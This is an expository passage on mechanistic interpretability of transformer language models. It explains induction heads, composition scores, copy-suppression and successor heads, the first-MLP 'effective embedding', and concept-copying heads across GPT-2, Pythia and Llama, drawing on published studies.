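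### A previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 Small

The toy circuit's two kinds of head also appear in one of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues described this circuit in 2022. It performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary had breakfast, John passed the milk to" with "Mary". The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, lists 26 heads in the circuit, in seven categories. Together they identify the names, detect which one occurs twice, and predict the other.

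The circuit includes a previous-token head, 4.11, and an induction head, 5.5. The first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head within it. At the second "John", an induction head matches the name and attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and". The match shows that "John" has occurred before, which is useful even though copying "and" would not help identify the recipient of the milk. Later inhibition heads receive this information about repeated names and make a "mover" head, which copies names to the output, attend less to "John".

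In GPT-2, unlike in a two-layer model, heads in several later layers can use an induction head's output. A deeper attention-only model could also allow this, so the difference probably comes from depth rather than from the MLP layers.

All 26 components of the indirect object identification circuit are attention heads, but the MLP layers between them still run, and tests of the circuit may leave them active. For example, in a comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a Redwood researcher described testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, starting with an experiment that included all the MLPs. A test with active MLPs can confirm that information gets from one head to another, but the information may pass through an MLP that responds to the first head.

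Only one MLP layer, the one in layer 4, sits between heads 4.11 and 5.5, but four more come before 4.11. Those four have already added to the previous token's vector by the time 4.11 reads it, so 4.11 could pass an MLP's output directly to 5.5. This is also why some researchers compute copying scores from the first MLP layer's output instead of the bare embedding. Whether the connection between two heads passes through an MLP is therefore a separate question from whether the information it carries came from one.

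### Looking for the link in the weights

The direct connection from 4.11 to 5.5 is the matrix MP, where P is the first head's OV matrix and M is the second head's QK matrix. Elhage and colleagues measured such connections with a composition score:

‖MP‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖P‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The score is high if the second head reads from the directions that the first head writes to. The score depends only on the weights, so we can compute it without running the model.

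Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied this score to pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. The results were mostly noise, and these heads did not reliably score higher than random heads.

One reason may be that two heads can communicate through a very small part of their weights. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's OV or QK matrix uses only 64 of them. Suppose a writing head and a reading head share exactly one direction, their other directions are random, and all the directions are equally strong. Their composition score would be about 0.039, compared with 0.036 for two unrelated heads. This difference would be hard to notice among 144 heads.

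Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix into its components with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u, with strength s. A head has 64 components, and each gets its own composition score. In the example, the shared component would score 0.125 and each of the others about 0.036, so the link would be obvious.

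This worked well for two of the three kinds of composition. One component of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The duplicate-token head 3.0 communicates with the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

Merullo and colleagues then checked that these components affect the model's behavior. They measured how much more the mover head attends to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although editing head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest strength s lowered it to 0.04. A few components therefore carry a large part of the signal,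 but selecting the strongest components doesn't find them.

In another test, they replaced only the signal in these directions with the signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. This removed an average of 97.5% of the correct name's lead in the logits, but changed the model's choice of name in only 35% of cases.

The method failed on the example of K-composition, the link from the previous-token head (4.11) to the induction head (5.5). No component stood out, and Merullo and colleagues found no evidence for a narrow channel between the two heads, even though earlier work had placed them in the same circuit. They went on to study the other links.

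The content of the messages may explain this. An inhibition head in this task only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, and a duplicate-token head only whether a token is a repeat, so one or two directions are enough for either. A previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which takes many directions. A strong link from such a head could be spread over so many components that none of them is unusual.

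A link of this kind should still raise the score of the two heads as a whole. With 16 shared directions instead of one, the score in the example would be about 0.068, nearly twice that of unrelated heads. But real heads don't read and write in random directions, and many may use the same ones, which would make linked and unrelated heads harder to tell apart. GPT-2's weights therefore don't establish how strong the direct link is. The composition score also excludes every route through an MLP, so a low score could mean that the MLP in layer 4 carries some of the information.

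For Pythia, one can't compute the K-composition score in this form, because the rotary encoding puts a rotation between the query matrix and the key matrix. The angle depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has a different QK matrix for every distance. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that one might use the query and key matrices separately. The Pythia models rotate only a quarter of each query and key, so one could also compute a score for the unrotated part. As with GPT-2's second route, the difficulty comes from the position encoding and would be the same without MLPs.

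Merullo and colleagues could still measure V-composition in Pythia-160M because it doesn't involve this rotation. They found an induction head with a strong connection to the main component of an inhibition head. So in Pythia, too, an induction head seems to provide input for later attention heads.

### Removing a head or an MLP layer

Saldaña Ulloa also tested how much each of the eight models depends on its best induction head. He set that head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model became at completing repeated sequences, a narrower ability than learning a task from a few examples. For comparison, he removed 24 random heads one at a time, and separately the MLP in the induction head's layer.

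| Model | Best prefix-matching score | Cost of removing that head | Cost of removing the MLP in its layer | Head's cost compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.935 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
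| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the number of standard deviations by which the drop in copying performance from removing the head exceeds the average drop for random heads. A negative drop means that the model copied slightly better without the component.

In Saldaña Ulloa's experiments, removing the MLP did more damage than removing the induction head in five models and less in three, though he describes the MLP's effect as comparable or larger and gives Pythia-70M as the example. The three exceptions, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, are also the only models in which removing the induction head did clearly more damage than removing a random head. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so a random sample of 24 may well include previous-token heads or other induction heads, which would make its best induction head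 stand out less.

An MLP layer is also much larger than a head. In a layer with H heads, the MLP has 2H times as many parameters as one head, which is 16 times as many in Pythia-70M and 32 times in Pythia-410M. A head can write to only a small part of the residual stream, while an MLP can write in any direction and contributes to many kinds of prediction. If removing an MLP makes the model worse in general, the model will usually become worse at copying too.

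Another part of the same paper shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Saldaña Ulloa removed heads, attention layers and MLPs one at a time to test whether any removal affected a model's ability to recognise a correct word differently from its ability to produce it. In GPT-2, the most damaging removal harmed production more than 100 times as much as the median removal. He built three measures of selective damage, but withdrew the results because all three mainly reflected how badly the removal had damaged the model overall.

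A fairer test would choose a head and an MLP whose removals change the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount, then measure which removal hurts copying more. It would also remove the MLPs in other layers, because without that control we can't tell whether the MLP next to the induction head is involved in induction.

The position of this MLP also limits what the experiment can show about what determines where an induction head attends. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP runs after the heads in its layer, and in Pythia it runs alongside them. Either way, it can't affect where the induction head in that layer attends. Removing it must therefore hurt performance in some other way, such as by disrupting further processing of the copied token or changing the input to induction heads in later layers. Testing whether an MLP affects where the head attends would require intervening on the MLPs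 in earlier layers.

There is some evidence that the best induction head in Pythia-160M has a specific role. The model predicts real words much better than illegal strings of letters, and removing the head hardly changed this difference (4.32 bits per byte before and 4.36 after). So the removal impaired copying without causing similar general damage.

### Several heads for one job

Removing the best induction head had little effect in GPT-2, although its prefix-matching score is above 0.93. The largest relative effect was in Pythia-70M, where removing the best head lowered the model's copying score by only about 12%. Other induction heads could be doing most of the copying. That redundancy would not depend on MLPs, since an attention-only model with 144 heads could have just as many extra induction heads.

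In the forum thread *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, Arthur Conmy reported giving GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of an induction head. Removing one of them increased the loss, but removing the other three decreased it, so a head can have this attention pattern and still make copying worse. These three may not meet the definition that Olsson and colleagues use, which also requires an induction head to raise the score of the token it attends to.

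Conmy wanted to know whether heads compensate for each other only because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to keep backup heads. His impression was that compensation also occurs without dropout, but less. The thread also describes GPT-Neo as performing indirect object identification through a composition of MLPs that is not yet understood. If this is right, two models of about the same size can divide one task between heads and MLPs in different ways, and a circuit found in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to other models of similar size.

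Changing the training data avoids the problem of spare heads, because it can affect all induction heads at once. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training text contributed to the formation of induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated part of the training, either leaving out the most influential texts (at most 10% of the data) or adding extra copies of them. Induction heads formed later or more weakly without these texts, and sooner with extra copies. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random texts made little difference.

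In-context learning rose and fell together with the induction heads. The paper calls this direct causal evidence of a link, but the experiment changed the training texts, and each text affects every weight in the model. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML files. They would also strengthen any MLP neuron or other kind of head that helps the model exploit repetition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the same data produce both induction heads and in-context learning, but weaker evidence that one produces the other.

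### Induction heads behind a bottleneck

Some newer models also change the attention layer itself. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 use multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the residual stream at each position into a short vector. All heads in a layer compute their values and the content part of their keys from this vector. A separate part of the key handles position and is computed from the uncompressed residual stream.

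S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads each. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer, because each needs keys and values that fit together.

The study lacks the comparison with ordinary attention that this explanation needs. Heads in an ordinary layer also read the same input, and GPT-Neo, which has no such bottleneck, has at least four heads with the induction pattern in one layer. S and colleagues note that they trained only one model, with one random seed, and that the choice of layer 12 may be specific to that model.

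The five heads are also weak examples, with induction scores between 0.19 and 0.25. These scores can't be compared directly with the scores near 1 in GPT-2 and Pythia, because S and colleagues measured theirs on short passages from children's stories. Such text is a less strict test than random tokens, because skip-trigram heads can score on it too.

The bottleneck does offer a new way to study how the heads connect. An induction head needs information about which token came before B, and in this model that information has to pass through a vector of 128 numbers. At layer 12, a linear classifier could identify the current token from this vector 73% of the time, compared with 97% from the full residual stream. S and colleagues did not test for the previous token. If a classifier could recover it too, the information written by the previous-token head would at least be available to the induction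 heads. The content part of the key has no rotation, so one could also compute composition scores for it, as for the unrotated part of Pythia's keys.

### Measuring the MLP's share

In a deep model, the output of a previous-token head may pass through many MLPs and other heads before it reaches an induction head. In GPT-2 Small, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 are in adjacent layers, so the output of 4.11 can reach 5.5 only directly or through the MLP in layer 4. This makes them a good pair for measuring how much the MLP contributes.

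One could run GPT-2 on repeated random tokens and replace the output of head 4.11 at B's position with its output from a text where a different token comes before B. In one run, the replacement would reach the key of head 5.5 only through the direct route, and in another, only through the MLP. If the query and the normalization factor stay fixed, the attention score is a linear function of the key, so the two changes in the score add up exactly to the change when the replacement takes both routes. The MLP's share is the change through the MLP divided by this total.

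Any match that remained after both replacements would have to come from another source. Replacing the outputs of all previous-token heads at once would show how much of it came from spare heads. If the head still attended to B after that, the position route would be the likely explanation, which one could test by replacing what the duplicate-token heads write at the second A.

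## Copying heads that read the first MLP layer's output

An induction head has to copy a token as well as find it. In an attention-only model, we can check for copying by multiplying the embedding, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, then applying the eigenvalue test to the product. We can compute the same product in a model with MLP layers, but the embedding alone may no longer describe the head's input.

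### Replacing the bare embedding

In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer runs before all heads except those in the first layer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested how much later layers still need the original embedding. They ran the model on 3,000 web documents and subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers apparently get a token's identity from what the first block added to the residual stream.

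For example, suppose the embedding of B is (1, 0) and the first MLP adds (0, 3), so later heads receive (1, 3). A head that reads only the second coordinate and raises B's score by that amount adds 3 to it. The old test, which uses a table built from the bare embedding, would give 0, and we would wrongly conclude that the head doesn't copy B.

GPT-2's first MLP layer may rewrite token embeddings partly because the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The direct path from input to output is then the table W_Eᵀ W_E, which is symmetric, so "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama" exactly as much as the reverse. The first MLP layer can break this symmetry by giving each token a new vector. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also use the first MLP's output to read heads in Pythia models, which have separate matrices for embedding and unembedding.

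The repair is to pass each token through the first MLP layer before applying the head. With m₀ for that layer, the two tables are:

| Attention-only model | Model with MLP layers |
|---|---|
| W_U W_OV W_E | W_U W_OV m₀(W_E) |

McDougall and colleagues call m₀(W_E) the "effective embedding". The layer is nonlinear, but as long as its input depends on only one token, we can run it once for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and store the results in another table with one vector per token.

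The repair therefore assumes that the first block's output depends mostly on the current token. In GPT-2, the first MLP's input also includes information that the first layer's heads have moved from earlier positions, which the formula omits. In Pythia, the blocks are parallel and the first MLP's input is only the token's embedding, so m₀(W_E) is exactly its output. Later heads in Pythia still receive the first-layer heads' output separately.

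The formula also drops the embedding, which stays in the residual stream beside the MLP's output. The deletion experiment justifies this for GPT-2 Small, but another model might keep using the embedding. Finally, the formula leaves out everything that the blocks between the first one and the head add to the token's vector.

### Name-mover heads

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small ends with heads that copy a name to the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called these name-mover heads and tested whether they copy names in general. The researchers took the residual stream at each name's position just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalization and the unembedding. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five highest-scoring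 tokens.

All three name movers had copy scores above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the sign of the OV matrix was reversed, these negative heads had copy scores of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

This version of the repair needs fewer assumptions than the formula. It uses the residual stream after the first block, which contains the embedding, the MLP's output and whatever the first-layer heads added, so none of them has to be negligible. It still skips the eight or more blocks between the first one and the name movers. Wang and colleagues also measured the heads on complete sentences, where those blocks contribute. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81.

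The attention-only account of copying therefore describes these heads well, at least for names. The test doesn't show that they would copy verbs or punctuation. It also can't show why they attend to one name and not the other, because that depends on their queries.

### A head that suppresses copies

McDougall and colleagues studied one of the negative heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

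In the repaired OV table, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten tokens whose scores fall most when the head attends to them, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. The result is similar in real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

The QK table needs a different input on the query side. In the example, the current token is "and", which can't explain why the head looks for "love". The relevant information is the model's running prediction, so McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and the first MLP's output for an earlier token as the key:

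W_U W_QK m₀(W_E)

For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matched that token better than it matched any other token. The match was much weaker when the first MLP's output was used on both sides of the comparison. The head therefore compares earlier tokens with a predicted token, rather than with the current token as an ordinary matching head does.

In an attention-only model, both sides of the QK table start from input tokens. Here, the query starts from a prediction, and the table doesn't show how the earlier layers, which include ten MLPs, produced that prediction.

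The repair can also describe a link between two heads. McDougall and colleagues used it to study what happens when a name mover's output enters the query of a later head. With W_OV from the name mover and W_QK from the later head, the table is

m₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK m₀(W_E)

When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more, and a group of backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads start to copy it. In this experiment, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The name movers affect the later heads' attention through Q-composition, which hardly mattered in the small two-layer models. But the table doesn't fully explain this effect, since parts of the name movers' output that point away from the name's unembedding vector affected the attention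 of head 10.7 slightly more than the part along it.

### How much of head 10.7 is explained

To find out how much of the head's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's score. They also replaced the contributions of most earlier tokens with an average, keeping only the 5% of them that the model was predicting most strongly. Then they measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

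share explained = 1 − (average divergence with the restricted head) / (average divergence without the head's direct effect)

Applying both restrictions gave 76.9%. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens could contribute gave 95.2%. The product of these last two figures is about 77%, so the errors of the two partial descriptions again compound.

This is a high share for one head on ordinary text, but it depends on the measure. The description explained 82% of the head's effect as measured by the average change in loss, and 45% by the stricter average absolute change. The test is also fairly lenient, since the same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads.

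It is also mainly a test of behaviour, because the restricted head keeps its original attention pattern for the tokens that pass the filter, whatever that pattern is based on. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues made the head compute its attention to each token only from how strongly the residual stream predicted that token. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% when they also included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Redwood Research found a similar gap for induction heads in a model without MLPs.

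The researchers tested the effective embedding separately. They chose cases where head 10.7 was especially useful and looked at the two tokens it attended to most, which received 0.21 of its attention on average. They kept only the part of each token's key input that lies along its effective embedding. Attention fell by a median of 0.09, and by at least 0.19 for a quarter of the tokens. The first MLP's output is thus enough to show what the head matches, but much of the attention score depends on what other layers have added.

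Other models show signs of the same mechanism. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the correct name in the indirect-object task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker instances in Pythia models, but they did not work out the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium or Pythia as they did for head 10.7.

### Successor heads

A copying head maps each token to itself. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the repaired OV table to find heads that map a token to the next one in an ordered list, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". They tested numbers, days, months, letters and a few other lists. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of all tokens, it raised the score of the successor more than that of any other member of the list.

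Such heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but not in every model. GPT-2 Large has none by this definition. In Pythia-1.4B, the best successor head scored eight times as high as the next best.

An OV matrix could in principle store each pair separately, with one association from "May" to "June" and another from "fifth" to "sixth". Gould and colleagues found that the output of the first MLP layer offers something more economical. It seems to contain one part for a token's place in its list and another for which list it belongs to:

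m₀("February") ≈ (second) + (month)

To test this, they trained a linear map to separate the two parts, then combined the place of one token with the list of another. The combined vector identified the intended token in every held-out case. The method also worked for most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. For example, combining the place of "VI" with the list of "January" gave "June".

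The separation is less clean when judged by the successor head's output. When the researchers passed the combined vectors through the head, it produced the right successor in 90% of the held-out cases but only 12.5% of those with Roman numerals. The parts that identify a token are therefore not quite the ones the head needs.

Gould and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to write each vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. For numbers, the most important feature usually depended on the last digit, so "3", "23" and "93" tended to share one. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head predicted "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They failed for days and letters.

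When the researchers switched off single neurons in the first MLP, the neurons that mattered most for finding a number's successor often fired at every tenth number. So the MLP contributes to the information that the head uses, but the bare embeddings may also contain this information. Computing the same head's successor score with W_U W_OV W_E would test this directly, but the paper's main results give the score only for the repaired table.

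Gould and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the first MLP and leaving out the head. They decoded the first MLP's output with a linear map trained to approximate the model's final predictions. Fewer than 1% of the decoded predictions were successors. The most likely token after "first" was "time", and after "Sunday" it was "morning". Both pairs are ordinary bigrams, so the first MLP represents the current token and the head increments it.

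The head also helps in real text. In 64 examples of numbered lists, it always raised the score of the correct next number or letter more than any other head. But incrementing accounted for only about 38% of the reduction in loss in the texts where the head helped. It also completed acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager", and sometimes copied. Checking only the successor entries of its table would miss these other uses.

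### Reading every head as a token table

The three studies so far chose a head or an operation first. Another line of work tries to read all of a model's heads from their weights. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, did this for GPT-2 Medium without the first MLP. They multiplied each head's QK and OV matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides and listed the token pairs with the largest entries. Some of the heads they present deal with word parts, gender or geography. They picked their examples by hand from 384 heads, so we can't infer from them what share of heads can be read this way.

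Tables from bare embeddings make sense in GPT-2, even though later layers of GPT-2 Small hardly need the embeddings. This may be because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the embedding of "love" is also the direction that raises the score of "love". A table from bare embeddings may therefore describe what a head does with a prediction of "love", as in the query of head 10.7, rather than what it does with the word "love" in the text.

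Dar and colleagues read MLP layers in the same way. They list the tokens closest to each neuron's input weight vector and those closest to its output weight vector. For about 5% of neurons, the two lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, often with a common topic such as months or organs. The lists show which single tokens would activate a neuron and which tokens it promotes. They can't show whether a neuron activates only when two inputs are present together, because that depends on the activation function, which the method leaves out.

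Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the repair much more widely. They defined 20 operations by lists of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris" for finding a capital. A head implements an operation if its OV table puts the right target among the top few tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. They passed tokens through the first MLP in five of their six models. The number of heads they found varies widely:

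| Model | Heads in total | Copying any word | Copying names | Country to capital | Year to next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 35 | 71 | 60 | 47 |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 15 | 25 | 17 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 11 | 27 | 26 | 14 |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 9 | 23 | 31 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 2 | 3 | 5 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 1 | 14 | 26 | not tested |

The Llama models have very few heads that copy words in general. The best head in the 8B model copied 18% of the tested words and the best in the 70B model 22%, compared with 53% in Pythia-6.9B. But the best name-copying heads in the two Llama models scored 71% and 83%. Llama's vocabulary is more than twice as large as Pythia's and has more variants of each word, which can fill the top places. Elhelo and Geva allowed for this by counting the top three tokens for Llama and only the top one for the other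 models, but that may not have been enough. The tables may also describe Llama's heads less accurately.

The exception to the repair is Llama-3.1 70B, for which Elhelo and Geva got better results without the first MLP, though they don't explain why. Its later heads may still rely on the original embedding, which the repair discards. One could check this by repeating the deletion experiment from GPT-2 Small on this model, or by using the sum of the embedding and the MLP's output, as in the copy score for name movers. Whatever the explanation, one has to establish which vector represents a token separately for each model.

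Elhelo and Geva checked their tables against the heads' actual output. In Llama-3.1 8B, they put each word at the end of a short prompt and forced the heads to attend only to it. For most operations, a head's score in the table correlated with its score in the running model at 0.71 to 0.95. In Pythia-12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for copying names lowered accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing the same number of random heads made no difference. But they removed up to 150 heads for each task, far more than the 23 that met their threshold for copying names.

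A table shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it ever does. In GPT-2 Small, the method found the known name movers and negative heads, along with 25 other heads that do similar things but aren't in any known circuit. Some of these 25 may be active in other tasks.

Elhelo and Geva labeled heads without using a fixed list of operations. They took the 30 tokens that each head transforms most strongly, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, with a share of 60 to 96% in middle and upper layers but 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time on whether there was a pattern. Early heads, such as previous-token heads, may be harder to label because they prepare information for later layers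 and don't write directly to the output scores.

### Why the repair stops at the first MLP

The repair works because the first MLP's input depends almost entirely on one token. By the second block, attention heads may have added information from other tokens, so the MLP's output can depend on a combination of tokens. A table with one row per token has about 50,000 rows, but a table with one row per pair of tokens would have 2.5 billion, and one for triples about 125 trillion.

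One can extend the table to later MLPs by excluding information from other tokens. In their test of head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues also ran GPT-2 Small with every earlier head allowed to attend only to the current token and the start of the text. This gives one vector per token that includes the outputs of all ten earlier MLPs. With this vector in place of the effective embedding, the median change in attention improved from −0.09 to −0.06. So later MLPs add something that depends on the token alone, but part of the head's input comes from context, which no table of single tokens can include.

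The later MLPs matter too. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well on the indirect-object task when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The circuit of attention heads doesn't explain what these later layers contribute.

A single-token table can sometimes predict what a head does with a vector shaped by several tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated their test with names of more than one token, which have no single row in the table. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and operation, the single-token scores predicted the heads' output about as well as before, or better. For these operations, later layers seem to represent a multi-token name much as the first MLP represents a single-token one.

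Copying probably carries over so well because a head can copy a word without using its context. "Jordan" is the same word after "Michael" as after "the King of", so a head can copy it in both cases using the same row of its table. A head that outputs Jordan's sport or capital needs input that distinguishes the person from the country. The first MLP's output doesn't make this distinction, because its table has only one row for "Jordan".

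## Induction on meaning in large language models

Large language models can use repetition in a text even when the repeated content is in other words or another language, where matching identical tokens doesn't help. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model seem to contribute to this ability.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues present three heads with high prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens. One copies repeated text literally, while the other two also do something more abstract:

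| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 in the paper's table, 26 in its text | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The paper gives two different layers for the pattern-matching head, 8 and 26. The difference matters because a head in layer 26 could use the output of many more MLP layers.

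Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on the same text in English, French and German. As the model processes a sentence in one language, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that comes next in meaning. Its attention jumps around a little because the languages order their words differently. The head doesn't always raise the score of the correct translation, which fits its low copying score. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

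The test for the pattern-matching head uses lines that each consist of two words, a colon and a number. The number depends on the kinds of words in the line. At the colon after "January bird", the head mostly attends to the line with "April fish" rather than the one with "grey bird", even though the latter repeats the word "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons goes to the correct positions.

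A head could do this without detecting specific pairs of words. Suppose each line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and each word of the right kind multiplies the head's attention weight on an earlier line by four. The weight is then 16 if both words are of the right kind, 4 if one is, and 1 if neither is. With one line for each of the four combinations, the correct line gets 16/25 of the attention, or 64%. So the 65% doesn't show that an MLP has combined the two words.

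Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and think they only make it plausible that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models.

### The same circuit with more abstract inputs

The hypothesis behind these examples is that a large model completes the pattern "A\* B\* … A" with B, where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B. Ordinary copying is the special case in which A\* is identical to A and B\* is identical to B.

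We can write this with the terms of the toy circuit. Suppose a word's vector is t + s, where t identifies the token and s represents its meaning. In a text with "my dog" followed later by "mon", a previous-token head adds P(t_my + s_my) to the stream at "dog". The induction head forms its query from t_mon + s_mon, so its attention score for "dog" contains the term

s_monᵀ M P s_my

If MP matches meanings, this term is large because "my" and "mon" mean the same thing, so the head attends to "dog". Its OV circuit can then copy the meaning of "dog", which later layers turn into "chien". On repeated random tokens, the meanings match whenever the tokens do, so the same head would pass the usual test for induction.

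Olsson and colleagues expected the QK circuits of the abstract heads, unlike those of the toy heads, to match on more than the previous token. They also expected the abstract heads to match and copy linguistic features instead of exact tokens. The researchers couldn't test this because of the model's MLP layers. The formula also doesn't specify whether s is already part of the embedding or whether attention heads or MLP layers add it.

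### Heads that copy whole words

A word of several tokens is a good test of induction on meaning, because its meaning may not be in any one token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy such words as units in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

The word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a prompt with a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". They recorded each head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w". Then they inserted this output into a run on a prompt whose first half had been replaced with other tokens, and measured how much more likely "ax" became after "w". A head that carries only the next token would carry "w", so a higher probability for "ax" suggests that the head carries the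 whole word. The head's concept copying score is this increase averaged over many words.

To find ordinary token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the next token. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. As a control, they checked whether any heads promote the second of several random tokens. Some do, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words and names.

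The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", token heads attend to the first token of its earlier occurrence, and concept heads attend to the last. Some heads do a bit of both.

The toy wiring therefore can't be the whole explanation for a concept head. At "wing", the only earlier token in the toy circuit's key would be "ax", but the token to be matched is three positions back, before the start of the word. Some other mechanism has to carry information about that token to "wing", and Feucht and colleagues' tests of attention and copying don't identify it.

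To test what the heads do, researchers replaced the outputs of the top concept heads or the top token heads with average outputs. The model had to continue a list of words that repeated or transformed an earlier list. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token heads had the opposite effect. Either kind was enough for copying English words. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

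With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both outputs kept much of the content but not the exact wording.

Feucht and colleagues also moved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B from one translation prompt to another. When the first prompt asked for a translation of the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and the second asked for a translation from Japanese into Chinese, the model answered the second with the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that later layers can express in different languages. This is good evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis about what the heads copy, but not for their hypothesis about how the heads find it.

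### Removing induction heads from few-shot tasks

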